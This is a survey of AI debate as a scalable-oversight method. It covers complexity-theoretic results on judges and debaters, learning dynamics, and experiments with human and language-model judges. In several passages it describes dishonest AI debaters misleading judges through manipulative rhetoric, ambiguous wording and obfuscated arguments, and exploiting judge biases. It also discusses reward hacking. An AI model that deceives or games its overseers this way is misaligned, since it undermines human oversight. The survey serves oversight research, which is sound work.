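The probability of each of Bob's statements depends only on how many of Alice's earlier choices beat it, so nobody has to write down all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ probabilities. The oracle can sample from this distribution. If Alice's choice were the best possible in every round, about 624,000 rounds would guarantee a result within 0.1 of the optimum for 1,000-bit statements. The number of rounds needed grows only in proportion to the length of the statements.

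### What this suggests for trained debaters

Neither of these papers discusses AI debate, so what follows is inference. The theory assumes ideal debaters, but a trained debater can only find statements that are within reach of its computing power. Even if the judge's rule is correct and the debater knows the right answer, it may be unable to write the statement the rule requires.

Some rules require less of the debaters than others. In Russell and Sundaram's protocol for P^NP, an NP oracle is enough to write the honest list, including all the proofs. A debater that can answer the individual questions and prove each yes answer can therefore write its winning statement. Under Fortnow's rules, a debater may know from the start that the answer is yes and still have nothing useful to submit. If two rules decide the same questions, it seems better to choose the one whose winning statements follow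 from the work of answering the question.

If Alice submits a statement with a small flaw, she loses only if Bob's statement happens to exploit that flaw, and Bob has to write his without seeing hers. An imperfect statement may therefore be good enough for an honest debater, but it may also be good enough for a dishonest one.

Fortnow's theorem means that proving a judge's rule correct isn't enough to show that training will find the statements the proof relies on. The theorem doesn't predict how often trained debaters will fail, because it concerns the hardest cases, and the questions people want to ask AI systems may be much easier.

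### Training as a game played many times

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models training as a game that two players repeat many times. Each player chooses from N = 2ⁿ possible statements, where n is the response length and may be in the hundreds or thousands. The players can adjust how they choose after each round.

A player's regret measures its learning by how much more it would have won by using the best single statement in every round, judged in hindsight. If both players' average regret shrinks towards zero in a zero-sum game, the mixtures of statements they have used over all the rounds approach optimal mixed strategies. A player can therefore learn an optimal strategy without knowing it in advance, but it needs an efficient way to choose its next statement.

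A debater can choose the statement that would have done best against everything the opponent has submitted so far. A program that can find this statement is called a best-response oracle. A debater who always chooses this way is easy to exploit, because each choice depends only on past rounds, which the opponent has also seen. With the circular judge, an opponent who predicts Alice's choice can beat her in every round, although she would win two rounds in three by choosing at random.

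*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) shows that estimating the value of a game with N statements takes time roughly proportional to √N, even if the oracle finds the best response to any mixed strategy in a single step. Without an oracle, the time is roughly proportional to N. The oracle therefore helps, but not nearly enough when statements are long, since √N is about 10¹⁵⁰ for 1,000-bit statements.

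Chen and colleagues avoid this limit with an oracle that adds random noise to each statement's past score before choosing the best one, which makes the player hard to predict. With this oracle, an algorithm published earlier by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala keeps total regret over T rounds to the order of √(T ln N). For 1,000-bit statements, average regret per round falls to about 0.1 after 70,000 rounds, up to a constant factor. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that controls a stricter measure of regret, which matters in games where one player's gain isn't the other's loss.

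These guarantees count each call to the oracle as a single step. But finding the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ statements is a hard search, and a language model asked for its best argument only approximates that search. The analysis therefore shows how players could learn if they were already good at finding responses, but not how they would become good at it.

The guarantees also apply to all the rounds taken together, whereas a developer usually keeps the last version of a model. With a circular judge, two debaters that keep adapting to each other could cycle indefinitely. Their average over training might be close to an equilibrium while the final version relies on stories that a debater arguing from expert opinion would easily beat. This is an inference from the theory, and Chen and colleagues did not observe it, but it is a reason to test a trained debater against several earlier versions of its opponent.

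Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps language models debate. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions about long texts that only the debaters could read, with up to five rounds and feedback from the judge. In one variant, they added random noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters. In another, the debaters randomly sampled each word instead of always choosing the most likely one. A third variant combined both changes.

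All three variants produced a higher share of correct verdicts than a control without noise. The combination gave the largest gain, with p = 0.045 on a one-sided test, and also reduced the number of debates that ended without an answer. The evidence is weak, since a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value and the researchers compared several variants on only 100 questions. The models didn't learn from one debate to the next, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would bring debaters close to an equilibrium.

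## Judges who read less or err more than the theorem assumes

The S2P limit assumes an ideal judge, who reads both statements in full and applies, without error, a rule written for the family of questions at hand. People and language models skim, misjudge some arguments and bring habits of their own. Some of these failings harm a single simultaneous exchange far more than they harm a long debate.

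### Reading a few bits

In a debate of many turns, a judge can read almost nothing and still reach the right verdict. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a family of questions as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge has to read. To keep this number small they use cross-examination, in which the debaters do the judge's work:

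1. The judge's rule is a circuit with m gates that takes the question and everything the debaters have said as its input.
2. When the debate is over, Alice writes down the output of every gate.
3. Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the final gate if Alice's own record names him as the winner.
4. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits, and then three bits of Alice's record, namely the output of that gate and its two inputs. If Bob's complaint is right, he wins.

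If Alice deserves to win, she can write a true record, and Bob has no false gate to point to. If she doesn't, her record either shows that she lost or contains a false gate. For a rule with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

A judge who reads only about log n bits can therefore decide everything in PSPACE. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also gives the judge a help text of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the judge can't read much less. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and a judge who flips coins and accepts an error rate of one third must still read at least log₂ n − 3.

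Cross-examination requires replies, because Bob can't point to a false gate in a record he hasn't seen. Alice can't even write the record without Bob's statement, which is part of the circuit's input. In the contest over the largest satisfying assignment, for example, some gates compare her assignment with his, so neither debater knows what those gates will output.

Other methods don't help either, as long as the judge flips no coins. The argument doesn't come from a published paper, but it needs only the definition of S2P. Suppose the judge can read the whole question but only about log n bits of the two statements, choosing which bit to read next based on the earlier ones. The judge's possible paths form a tree. At each fork, the judge reads one bit of Alice's statement or one of Bob's, and each path ends with a winner. With 20 bits there are about a million paths.

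A winning statement is now easy to check, because Alice's statement wins if no path that agrees with it ends in a win for Bob. So every yes and every no has a proof that a polynomial-time procedure can check, which puts the family in both NP and coNP. But the procedure doesn't need the debaters to supply the proof:

1. Work backwards from the ends of the paths. Where the judge reads one of Alice's bits, give the fork to Alice if at least one of its two branches is hers. Where the judge reads one of Bob's bits, give the fork to Bob if at least one branch is his.
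2. If Alice has a winning statement, she can take each bit from it, and the judge ends at a win for her whatever Bob's bits are. The first fork is therefore hers.
3. If Bob has a winning statement, the first fork is his for the same reason.
4. The definition of S2P guarantees that one of them has a winning statement, so the owner of the first fork is right.

The tree has only polynomially many forks, so all of this takes polynomial time. The format can decide only problems in P, which the judge could have solved without any debaters.

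The same calculation applies to a judge who reads more. Working through a tree in which each path reads r bits takes roughly 2ʳ steps. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture, deciding whether a formula with n variables has a satisfying assignment takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero. If this conjecture is true, a judge without coins who decides this from two simultaneous statements must read a number of bits proportional to n. In a long debate, about log n bits would be enough.

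If Bob can reply to Alice, a judge who reads only about log n bits can decide every problem in NP. Alice submits an assignment, Bob names a clause of the formula that it violates, and the judge reads the name and the few variables in that clause. The format can't decide anything beyond NP, because a polynomial-time procedure that has Alice's statement can go through every path the judge could take and check whether any reply beats it. In general, this judge can decide the same problems with k alternating turns as a judge who reads everything can decide with k − 1, because the debaters use the last turn to point to the fault.

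### Flipping coins

A judge who reads only part of a proof can partly compensate by choosing at random which bits to read. By the PCP theorem, a debater can rewrite a proof of any NP statement so that a judge who flips about log n coins and reads a constant number of the proof's bits will accept it if it is sound and probably reject it if it isn't. The rewriting spreads any mistake across the whole text, so a few random checks are likely to find it.

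In a single simultaneous exchange, Alice can submit such a proof if the problem is in NP, and Bob can if it is in coNP. A judge with coins can therefore decide every problem in these two classes while reading only a few bits. It can't decide anything outside S2P, because a judge that reads more could try every coin sequence and take the majority verdict.

When debaters take turns, a judge who reads only the same few bits can decide everything that a judge who reads the whole debate could. *Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) proves this for any fixed number of turns. Each debater writes in an error-correcting code, which keeps a text readable even if some of its bits are wrong. The last speaker copies out the opponent's earlier statements and adds a randomly checkable proof that the judge's rule, applied to the whole debate, names the last speaker as the winner.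 The judge then checks a few bits of the proof and compares a few bits of the copies with the originals. This doesn't work when both sides speak once at the same time, because neither has read the other's statement, which the proof must cover.

Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed that in debates with polynomially many turns, a judge who flips about log n coins and reads a constant number of the debaters' bits can decide every problem in PSPACE. Feigenbaum calls such debates probabilistically checkable. This doesn't contradict the minimum of about log n bits that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved, because they also count the bits that the judge reads from the question.

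| What the judge does | One statement each, at the same time | One statement and one reply | Polynomially many turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | S2P | Σ2P | PSPACE |
| Reads about log n bits, no coins | P | NP | PSPACE |
| Flips about log n coins, reads a constant number of bits | at least NP and coNP, at most S2P | Σ2P | PSPACE |

Short answers also weaken private questioning, which can otherwise decide any problem in PSPACE in one round. Kiwi and colleagues imagine an undecided voter who questions a Republican and a Democrat separately. The Republican has stolen the Democrat's briefing book and so knows how the Democrat will answer. If the voter flips about log n coins and each answer has constant length, the voter can settle any question in NP, but only questions in P if both candidates may choose their strategies at random. The stolen book doesn't help against a random strategy,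 because it shows how likely the Democrat is to choose each strategy but not which one the Democrat chose.

A judge may also read everything but remember little. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, in *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, studied a judge who reads a debate once from beginning to end with about log n bits of memory. Without coins, this judge can decide only problems in P, however long the debate runs. Cross-examination doesn't help, because by the time Bob points to a false step, the judge has already read past it and can't go back. With about log n coin flips, the judge can again decide every problem in PSPACE. So a judge with few coins and little time can still decide a great deal from a long debate, even if the judge can read or remember only a little of it.

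### A judge with limited patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge who can consider only limited evidence. They describe the world as a long list of features, some of which determine the answer to a question. The debaters take turns making arguments, each of which reveals the value of one feature. Debaters can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge considers at most N features from each side, then estimates the answer from what it has seen, ignoring why the debaters chose those features.

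If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them, and the judge gets it right. If it depends on even one more, the debate can fail. Suppose N is ten, and the answer is yes only if eleven unlikely conditions all hold, which they do. Alice can show that ten of them hold. Bob talks about something else, and the judge, who thinks the eleventh almost certainly fails, says no. Or suppose the question is whether an odd number of eleven fair coins show heads. After seeing ten, the judge still thinks both answers are equally likely.

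A single exchange does no worse than taking turns in these examples, but it does worse when a debater can raise distractions. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, a debater reveals a problem that seems to rule out the right answer, and the opponent has to reveal a second, equally unlikely feature that fixes it. In a debate with replies, the honest side needs one argument per problem, but in a single exchange it has to guess which problems will come up. If there are 100 possible problems and each side may reveal ten features, a dishonest debater who raises one problem at random will usually go unanswered, since the honest side can cover at most ten.

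Kovařík and Carey show that when the features are independent pieces of evidence, like the results of separate surveys, the arguments add up. Each side then does best to present its strongest arguments whatever the opponent does, so neither needs to reply. The judge can still go wrong by considering too few arguments. Suppose Alice's arguments have strengths 3, 2, 2 and 2, and Bob's have strengths 4, 1 and 1. Alice has the stronger case overall, by 9 to 6. With one argument each, Bob wins by 4 to 3. With two each they tie, and with three Alice wins by 7 to 6.

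They also prove a guarantee for questions in which each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. Each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. After N arguments from each side, the judge's estimate is within L/2^√N of the truth (with √N rounded down), where L is the most the answer can vary. For N = 100, the error is at most about a thousandth of L. In the proof, one debater reveals digits in a fixed order whatever the opponent does, so the guarantee also holds for a single exchange.

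Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of speakers in a turn-based debate changes the result by much, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. Designers can't use this check when both sides speak once, at the same time, so they have to find errors another way.

### Language models as judges

The theorem assumes that the judge can carry out any polynomial-time rule, and a language model may not be able to. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can compute. Theorists usually keep the number of layers fixed while the input grows. They distinguish a transformer that answers at once from one that first writes intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, which it can then read like the rest of its input.

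According to results summarised in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), a transformer that doesn't write out steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits with polynomially many gates, some of which may take a majority vote of their inputs, and a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work they can do in sequence. *Let Me Think!* (2025) concludes that, under standard assumptions, such a transformer can't tell whether two points in a network are connected.

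Written steps remove this limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer that writes T steps can imitate any circuit with T gates. In an experiment in the same paper, small transformers that had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects without written steps were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's proof that transformers writing a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers an alternative that also allows polynomial-time computation, in which the network repeats its layers instead of writing steps.

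A model that reasons in writing can therefore, in principle, be the judge that the theorem requires, but some rules would take impractically many steps. For example, the earlier method for replacing mixed strategies with lists had the judge compare about 156 million pairs of statements. Even with only one written step per pair, the record would be about 600 times as long as the 256,000-token window that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example of what a real transformer can read.

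A judge's inability to write steps matters less than it seems, because the debaters can write them. In Russell and Sundaram's protocol for P^NP, the judge looks for the first question that the two lists answer differently. Each debater can add a full record of running the procedure on that debater's answers and of checking each proof, which leaves the judge with three tasks.

1. It rejects a statement that contains a faulty step. It can check all the steps in parallel, since each depends on only a few symbols.
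2. It finds the first question on which the answers differ, which it can also do in parallel.
3. It names the side that answered yes, whose proof it has already checked.

All of this is within TC⁰, so a transformer without written steps could in theory judge any question in P^NP. This works because each debater's record depends only on that debater's own answers. It wouldn't work for a rule that requires a long calculation mixing the two statements.

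These theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. Training may not find that setting, and a model that can follow a rule may not follow it reliably.

### One error among 10³⁰¹ statements

A winning statement must beat every possible opposing statement, so a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the guarantee holds. There are about 10³⁰¹ statements of 1,000 bits. If the judge wrongly prefers only one in 10⁵⁰ of them to Alice's honest statement, about 10²⁵¹ statements still beat hers, and an ideal Bob will find one.

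Real debaters don't search that well, but training rewards them for finding such errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that do alignment research. Optimisation removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so those left are mostly the ones people are least likely to notice.

A judge's errors do less harm if they are random and independent each time, because a designer can then repeat the judgement and take the majority. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) counts only systematic error as a threat, on the expectation that random errors will average out over training. Its argument requires a limit on how far human judgements deviate systematically from the truth, and another on how far a model trained to imitate those judgements deviates from them. The sketch leaves open how low those limits have to be.

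The judge's errors can also follow no pattern but stay the same every time. Suppose the judge always gets the same 1% of pairs of statements wrong. In a single simultaneous exchange, Alice, the honest side, can protect herself if she has many winning statements and picks one at random. If statements are 1,000 bits long and she has about 208,000 winning ones, very probably no lie beats more than 2% of them. Replies make these errors more dangerous, because Bob sees which statement Alice picked and only has to find a reply that the judge wrongly prefers to it, which almost certainly exists. If Alice has only one winning statement, Bob can prepare for it whether or not he can reply.

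Most of people's mistakes aren't scattered like this. A judge may accept a long proof because they missed a gap on page seven. A reply helps here because the opponent can point to the gap and the judge can look again.

Pointing doesn't help when the judge responds to the style of an argument. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, each side had a rebuttal turn, and verdicts still moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used manipulative rhetoric. The researchers kept only debates in which the rhetoric swayed at least one language-model judge, so the figure probably overstates the effect of such rhetoric in general.

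One proposal builds the expected errors into the debate. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that a person answers at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the person's answers with his own on questions of his choice, up to a fraction ε of the total. Alice can then win only with an argument that survives errors on that many questions.

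The fraction depends on which questions are counted. A person may be right about nearly all questions that come up in ordinary life but wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters raise. A commenter on the post added that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few answers that matter to the question at hand.

This rule would need some adapting for a single simultaneous exchange. If the judge compares the two statements and gives one overall verdict, Bob only has to replace that verdict, and he wins whenever his allowance covers it. Alice's statement would have to contain several independent arguments that the judge assesses separately, so that she can lose some of them and still win the debate.

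### A habit in place of a rule

Even a judge who reads everything and makes no errors may apply the wrong rule. Different families of questions need different rules, but a judge who always chooses the more convincing text applies the same one to all of them.

Russell and Sundaram's protocol requires the judge to look only at the first difference between the two lists, which is unlikely to be anyone's natural way of reading two long documents. A judge who instead follows the sensible habit of preferring the list with more sound proofs could easily choose the dishonest one, because it may contain one false "no" near the start and be true from there on.

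The habit of rating each text separately and choosing the one with the higher score isn't a problem in itself. Reward models, which score answers in the training of chatbots, usually work like this. Suppose the score takes polynomial time to compute and the designer may tailor it to the family of questions. Such a judge can decide exactly the problems in P^NP:

- With an NP oracle, a procedure can find the best score available to each side by repeatedly halving the range of possible scores, and then see who wins. The judge therefore can't decide anything outside P^NP.
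- The contest over the largest satisfying assignment already works by scores, since the judge only has to compare the sizes of the valid assignments. Every problem in P^NP reduces to a question of that type, as Mark Krentel showed in the 1980s.

Since S2P is probably no larger than P^NP, comparing separate scores loses little or nothing, provided the score suits the question.

If the score measures how convincing a text is, the side with the right answer has a winning statement only when the most convincing possible text argues for that answer. The debate safety case raises the worry that some false claims may have compelling defences and some true ones may not. Carro and colleagues use "judge hacking" to mean AI systems learning to exploit a judge's prior beliefs and biases.

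A designer can try to replace the judge's habit with an instruction, such as "find the first point on which the statements disagree and check the evidence there", but it is hard to verify from outside whether the judge follows it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges of this sort as an open problem. Cross-examination requires both debaters to know the judge's circuit, and the inner workings of a language model don't give them a usable description of its rule. They can learn what such a judge rewards only from its verdicts.

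## What experiments with single-turn debate have found

In experiments with people or language models as judges, going from one round of debate to several has usually made little difference to accuracy. In theory, extra rounds allow a judge to decide far more questions. The experiments don't contradict this, because the researchers didn't choose questions for which the theory predicts a difference.

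### Two arguments about a story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to a single simultaneous exchange. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, each supported by one to three short quotations. Every question had one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer, and neither was written in reply to the other. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

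The 194 crowd workers who acted as judges had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with the whole story on screen. In one condition they saw only the story, in another they also saw the quotations, and in a third they saw the arguments as well. They did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments. On the largest group of questions, about half of them, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

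In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Parrish and colleagues thought this might be because the two arguments were written independently, since a writer who hasn't seen the false argument can't point out what is wrong with it.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether counter-arguments help judges by having another group of writers add them to existing arguments. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each. They were right 72.8% of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. With quotations but no arguments, they were right 74.8%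 of the time at both stages.

In a second version, the pay scheme encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. When judges saw arguments, the share of right answers rose from 60.6% at the first verdict to 64.7% at the second, but it rose almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, when they saw none. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

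These two studies are now mainly of historical interest. Later researchers hid the story from the judge, so that the debaters knew things the judge couldn't look up. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped in this setup when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

### One round against several

In the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo debaters argued over QuALITY questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. A tool marked which quotations were genuine. Each debater wrote the first of three rounds without seeing the opponent's argument. Without debate, model judges were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, and human judges 60%. After three rounds, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%.

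Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six on 400 questions. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments, because a debater needs at least three to criticise its opponent in one round and defend itself in the next. When human judges chose wrongly, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually because it had picked poor quotations.

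Debates about a story the judge can't read are a special case, so *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, logic, science and picture questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models of equal or lower ability as judges. Cutting the debate from three simultaneous rounds to one, which leaves only the openings each side writes without seeing the other's, had no significant effect on the judges' accuracy.

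Having the debaters take turns instead of writing at the same time also made no significant difference, whereas in the 2025 debates described earlier, turn-taking favoured the second speaker. Those debates were about subjective questions, where there may be less evidence to keep the judge on one side.

On text questions without hidden information, debate gave the judges little help. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate than without it (p = 0.037), but the gain for Gemini Pro 1.0 wasn't significant. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

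Kenton and colleagues then measured the debaters' skill using only opening arguments, so each side spoke just once in this part of the study. They paired five debaters against one another 512 times and rated them by their wins, as chess players are rated. Every debater had a higher rating when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one, so the truth had an advantage on these questions even without replies. Stronger debaters also made the judge slightly more accurate on questions about hidden texts.

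Carro and colleagues published the most recent study with human judges in October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known technologies in three rounds of simultaneous turns, each at most 100 words. Debate helped the human judges, but a baseline in which a single adviser argued for one answer did not, and accuracy there went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved (p = 0.044) and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though not significantly (p = 0.068).

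The table collects the accuracy figures from these studies. In every row, the debaters wrote the first round blind.

| Questions | Judge | No debate | One round | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories on screen, first study | people | 73.3% | 71.7% | – |
| Stories on screen, follow-up | people | 74.8% | 72.8% | 72.2% (two) |
| Stories hidden from the judge | language model | 48% | – | 76% (three) |
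| Stories hidden from the judge | people | 60% | – | 88% (three) |
| Little-known technologies | people | 41.3% | – | 57.6% (three) |
| Little-known technologies | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | – | 90.4% (three) |
| Little-known technologies | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | – | 79.0% (three) |

In the first two rows, "no debate" means judges had the story and the quotations but no arguments. The figures in the first row are for the largest group of questions.

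### Debaters trained to win

The language models that debated in these studies were ordinary chatbots instructed to do so. Kenton and colleagues suggest that extra rounds might matter more once models have learned through training to use them to attack what the opponent said.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared models trained to argue for a single turn with models trained for two. Judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates, so the chance to rebut did not measurably improve their accuracy, even after training.

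The same experiment compared debate with double consultancy. With one turn each, the two formats differ only in how the models are trained, since each model writes one speech without reading the other's. Judges were equally accurate in both at the start of training, but later they were more accurate with the models trained as debaters. The researchers suggest that rewarding a model for winning debates teaches it habits that help a judge find the right answer. Single-turn debate may therefore work better when developers train the debaters against opponents.

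Researchers at Anthropic also tried single-turn debate in 2023. According to Khan and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers trained the debaters by reinforcement learning and used no human judges. Kenton and colleagues call the results promising.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the clearest sign that replies can help. It uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward for the model in training and compares three formats, in which Alice speaks alone, Bob speaks after her, or Alice then answers Bob. With a deliberately weakened judge, both the judge's agreement with the right answers and the trained model's accuracy were highest with three turns, lower with two and lowest with one. Three turns with the weak judge gave nearly the same model accuracy as two turns with the standard judge. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the third turn did not help.

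This fits the idea that a judge needs replies most when it can't solve the problem itself. But the comparison doesn't include a format in which both sides write without seeing the other's text. Going from one turn to two adds an opponent as well as a reply, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Bob having read Alice's text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a similar setup, in which the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument.

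In other recent studies, several models discuss a question among themselves, and the best number of rounds varies. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debate to judge whether a chatbot's response to an attack was harmful. Without debate, agreement with the correct labels was κ = 0.571, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
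|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

The first round brought about three quarters of the total gain, and one round cost about 70% as much as three.

In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback for one to five rounds. Accuracy was highest, at 79.7%, after a single round, and longer discussions sometimes got stuck in loops. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three models spoke in turn and decided by majority, and most of the improvement on 50 hard science questions came between the first round and the fourth. In both studies the models could read each other's contributions and change their minds, so the results are weak evidence about two opponents who can't do either.

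### How consistently model judges compare two texts

In a single exchange, everything depends on one comparison of two texts. Language models make such comparisons with several known biases.

Model judges can favor an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues showed judges the same debate twice with the two answers swapped, and the verdict sometimes changed. GPT-3.5-Turbo was affected most, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its decision while remaining more than 98% confident. Kenton and colleagues found that position affected judges more in debates than when they answered questions directly. Showing both orders and averaging made the results less variable but didn't remove the preference, so Kenton and colleagues recommend just putting the right answer in a random position.

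Model judges also prefer longer texts. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer versions won more often, which is why most later experiments limit length. People have a milder form of this bias. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment, every ten extra words made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer an argument supported, and each extra quotation added 4.2 points. With a length limit, both sides can use all the space, so length alone shouldn't favour either of them. The bias is a greater risk when comparing two drafts where length isn't controlled, as in the comparisons used to train chatbots.

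A judge can also have circular preferences, as in the earlier example of the story, the statistic and the expert. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared answers from groups of three models and found circular preferences in all four scenarios when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. They were generally more common when the models were closer in ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo had more of them, at a similar rate in every scenario. The researchers think it couldn't tell good answers from worse ones and relied on its biases instead.

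*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o rated pairs of answers on a five-point scale, about 2% of its comparisons among three texts were inconsistent. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was less consistent. Asking judges to reason in writing before ranking a pair made them more accurate, but they also more often gave circular rankings, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This suggests that accuracy and consistency are partly separate skills.

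Circles may occur in more than 2% of cases in debate, because that rate comes from ordinary answers, and nobody had searched for texts that would confuse the judge. Two strong debaters given the same question will also tend to write texts of similar quality, and circles are most common among such texts.

Rewording the instructions doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to *ELSPR* (2025), researchers tried six prompt templates and gained little. Two other remedies look better:

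- The judge can give each text a score on its own and compare the scores. Numbers can't form a circle, and the judgment-distribution paper found hardly any inconsistency with this method. As the previous section explained, a score suited to the question costs the format little or nothing in theory.
- The judge can write down its criteria before it compares the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a model's preferences shifted a great deal with the particular pair of answers it saw, and that explicit criteria substantially reduced the shifts.

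Written criteria also bring the judge closer to the fixed rule that the theory assumes.

### Debaters who couldn't be pinned down

In theory, replies let the honest debater challenge the specific lie, but early human debaters often managed to evade such challenges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. People who understood a physics problem well debated it before a judge who didn't. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

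Barnes and colleagues first had debaters take turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. They started with crowd workers as judges, then switched to capable, motivated people who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and concluded that free-text debates wouldn't achieve this.

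The dishonest debater could ignore a question or claim not to understand it. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "varying" meant and asked a question in return. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the two sides repeated their best points in different words. A debater could also win by getting the judge to accept a misleading way of breaking down the problem, then reaching a false conclusion through statements that were each true.

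Barnes and colleagues therefore gave the debate a fixed structure:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time.
3. Each debater either accepts an objection or challenges it.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.
5. The judge decides the whole debate on the last, narrow dispute.

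This resembles the halving protocol for counting primes. The researchers had both sides move simultaneously because they worried that speaking first or last would give an advantage, and because they wanted each side to build a case as well as attack one. In every round, the two sides make an exchange without seeing each other's statements first, but the objections and the choice of the next dispute depend on what the other side has written.

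The next problem was that dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguous terms. One argued that the iceberg's displacement would increase when the air escaped, so the water would spill over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the opponent could switch to the meaning that made that step true. The researchers responded by adding cross-examination, which let the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from when it made the claim, before it knew which step was under attack.

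Limiting each debater to one speech changes the problem of ambiguous wording but doesn't solve it. The dishonest debater can't switch meanings after an objection, because the text is already fixed. But the honest debater can't ask which meaning was intended, and a judge who doesn't know the subject has to notice the double meaning alone. An honest debater who expects the trick can explain both meanings in advance if there are only a few likely tricks.

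Barnes and Christiano later reported in *Debate update* that structured debate dealt with evasion but exposed a more serious weakness. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. For example, RSA-2048 is a very large number known not to be prime, although nobody has found its factors. The dishonest side claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest side knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell which, so being able to choose which one to attack helps it little.

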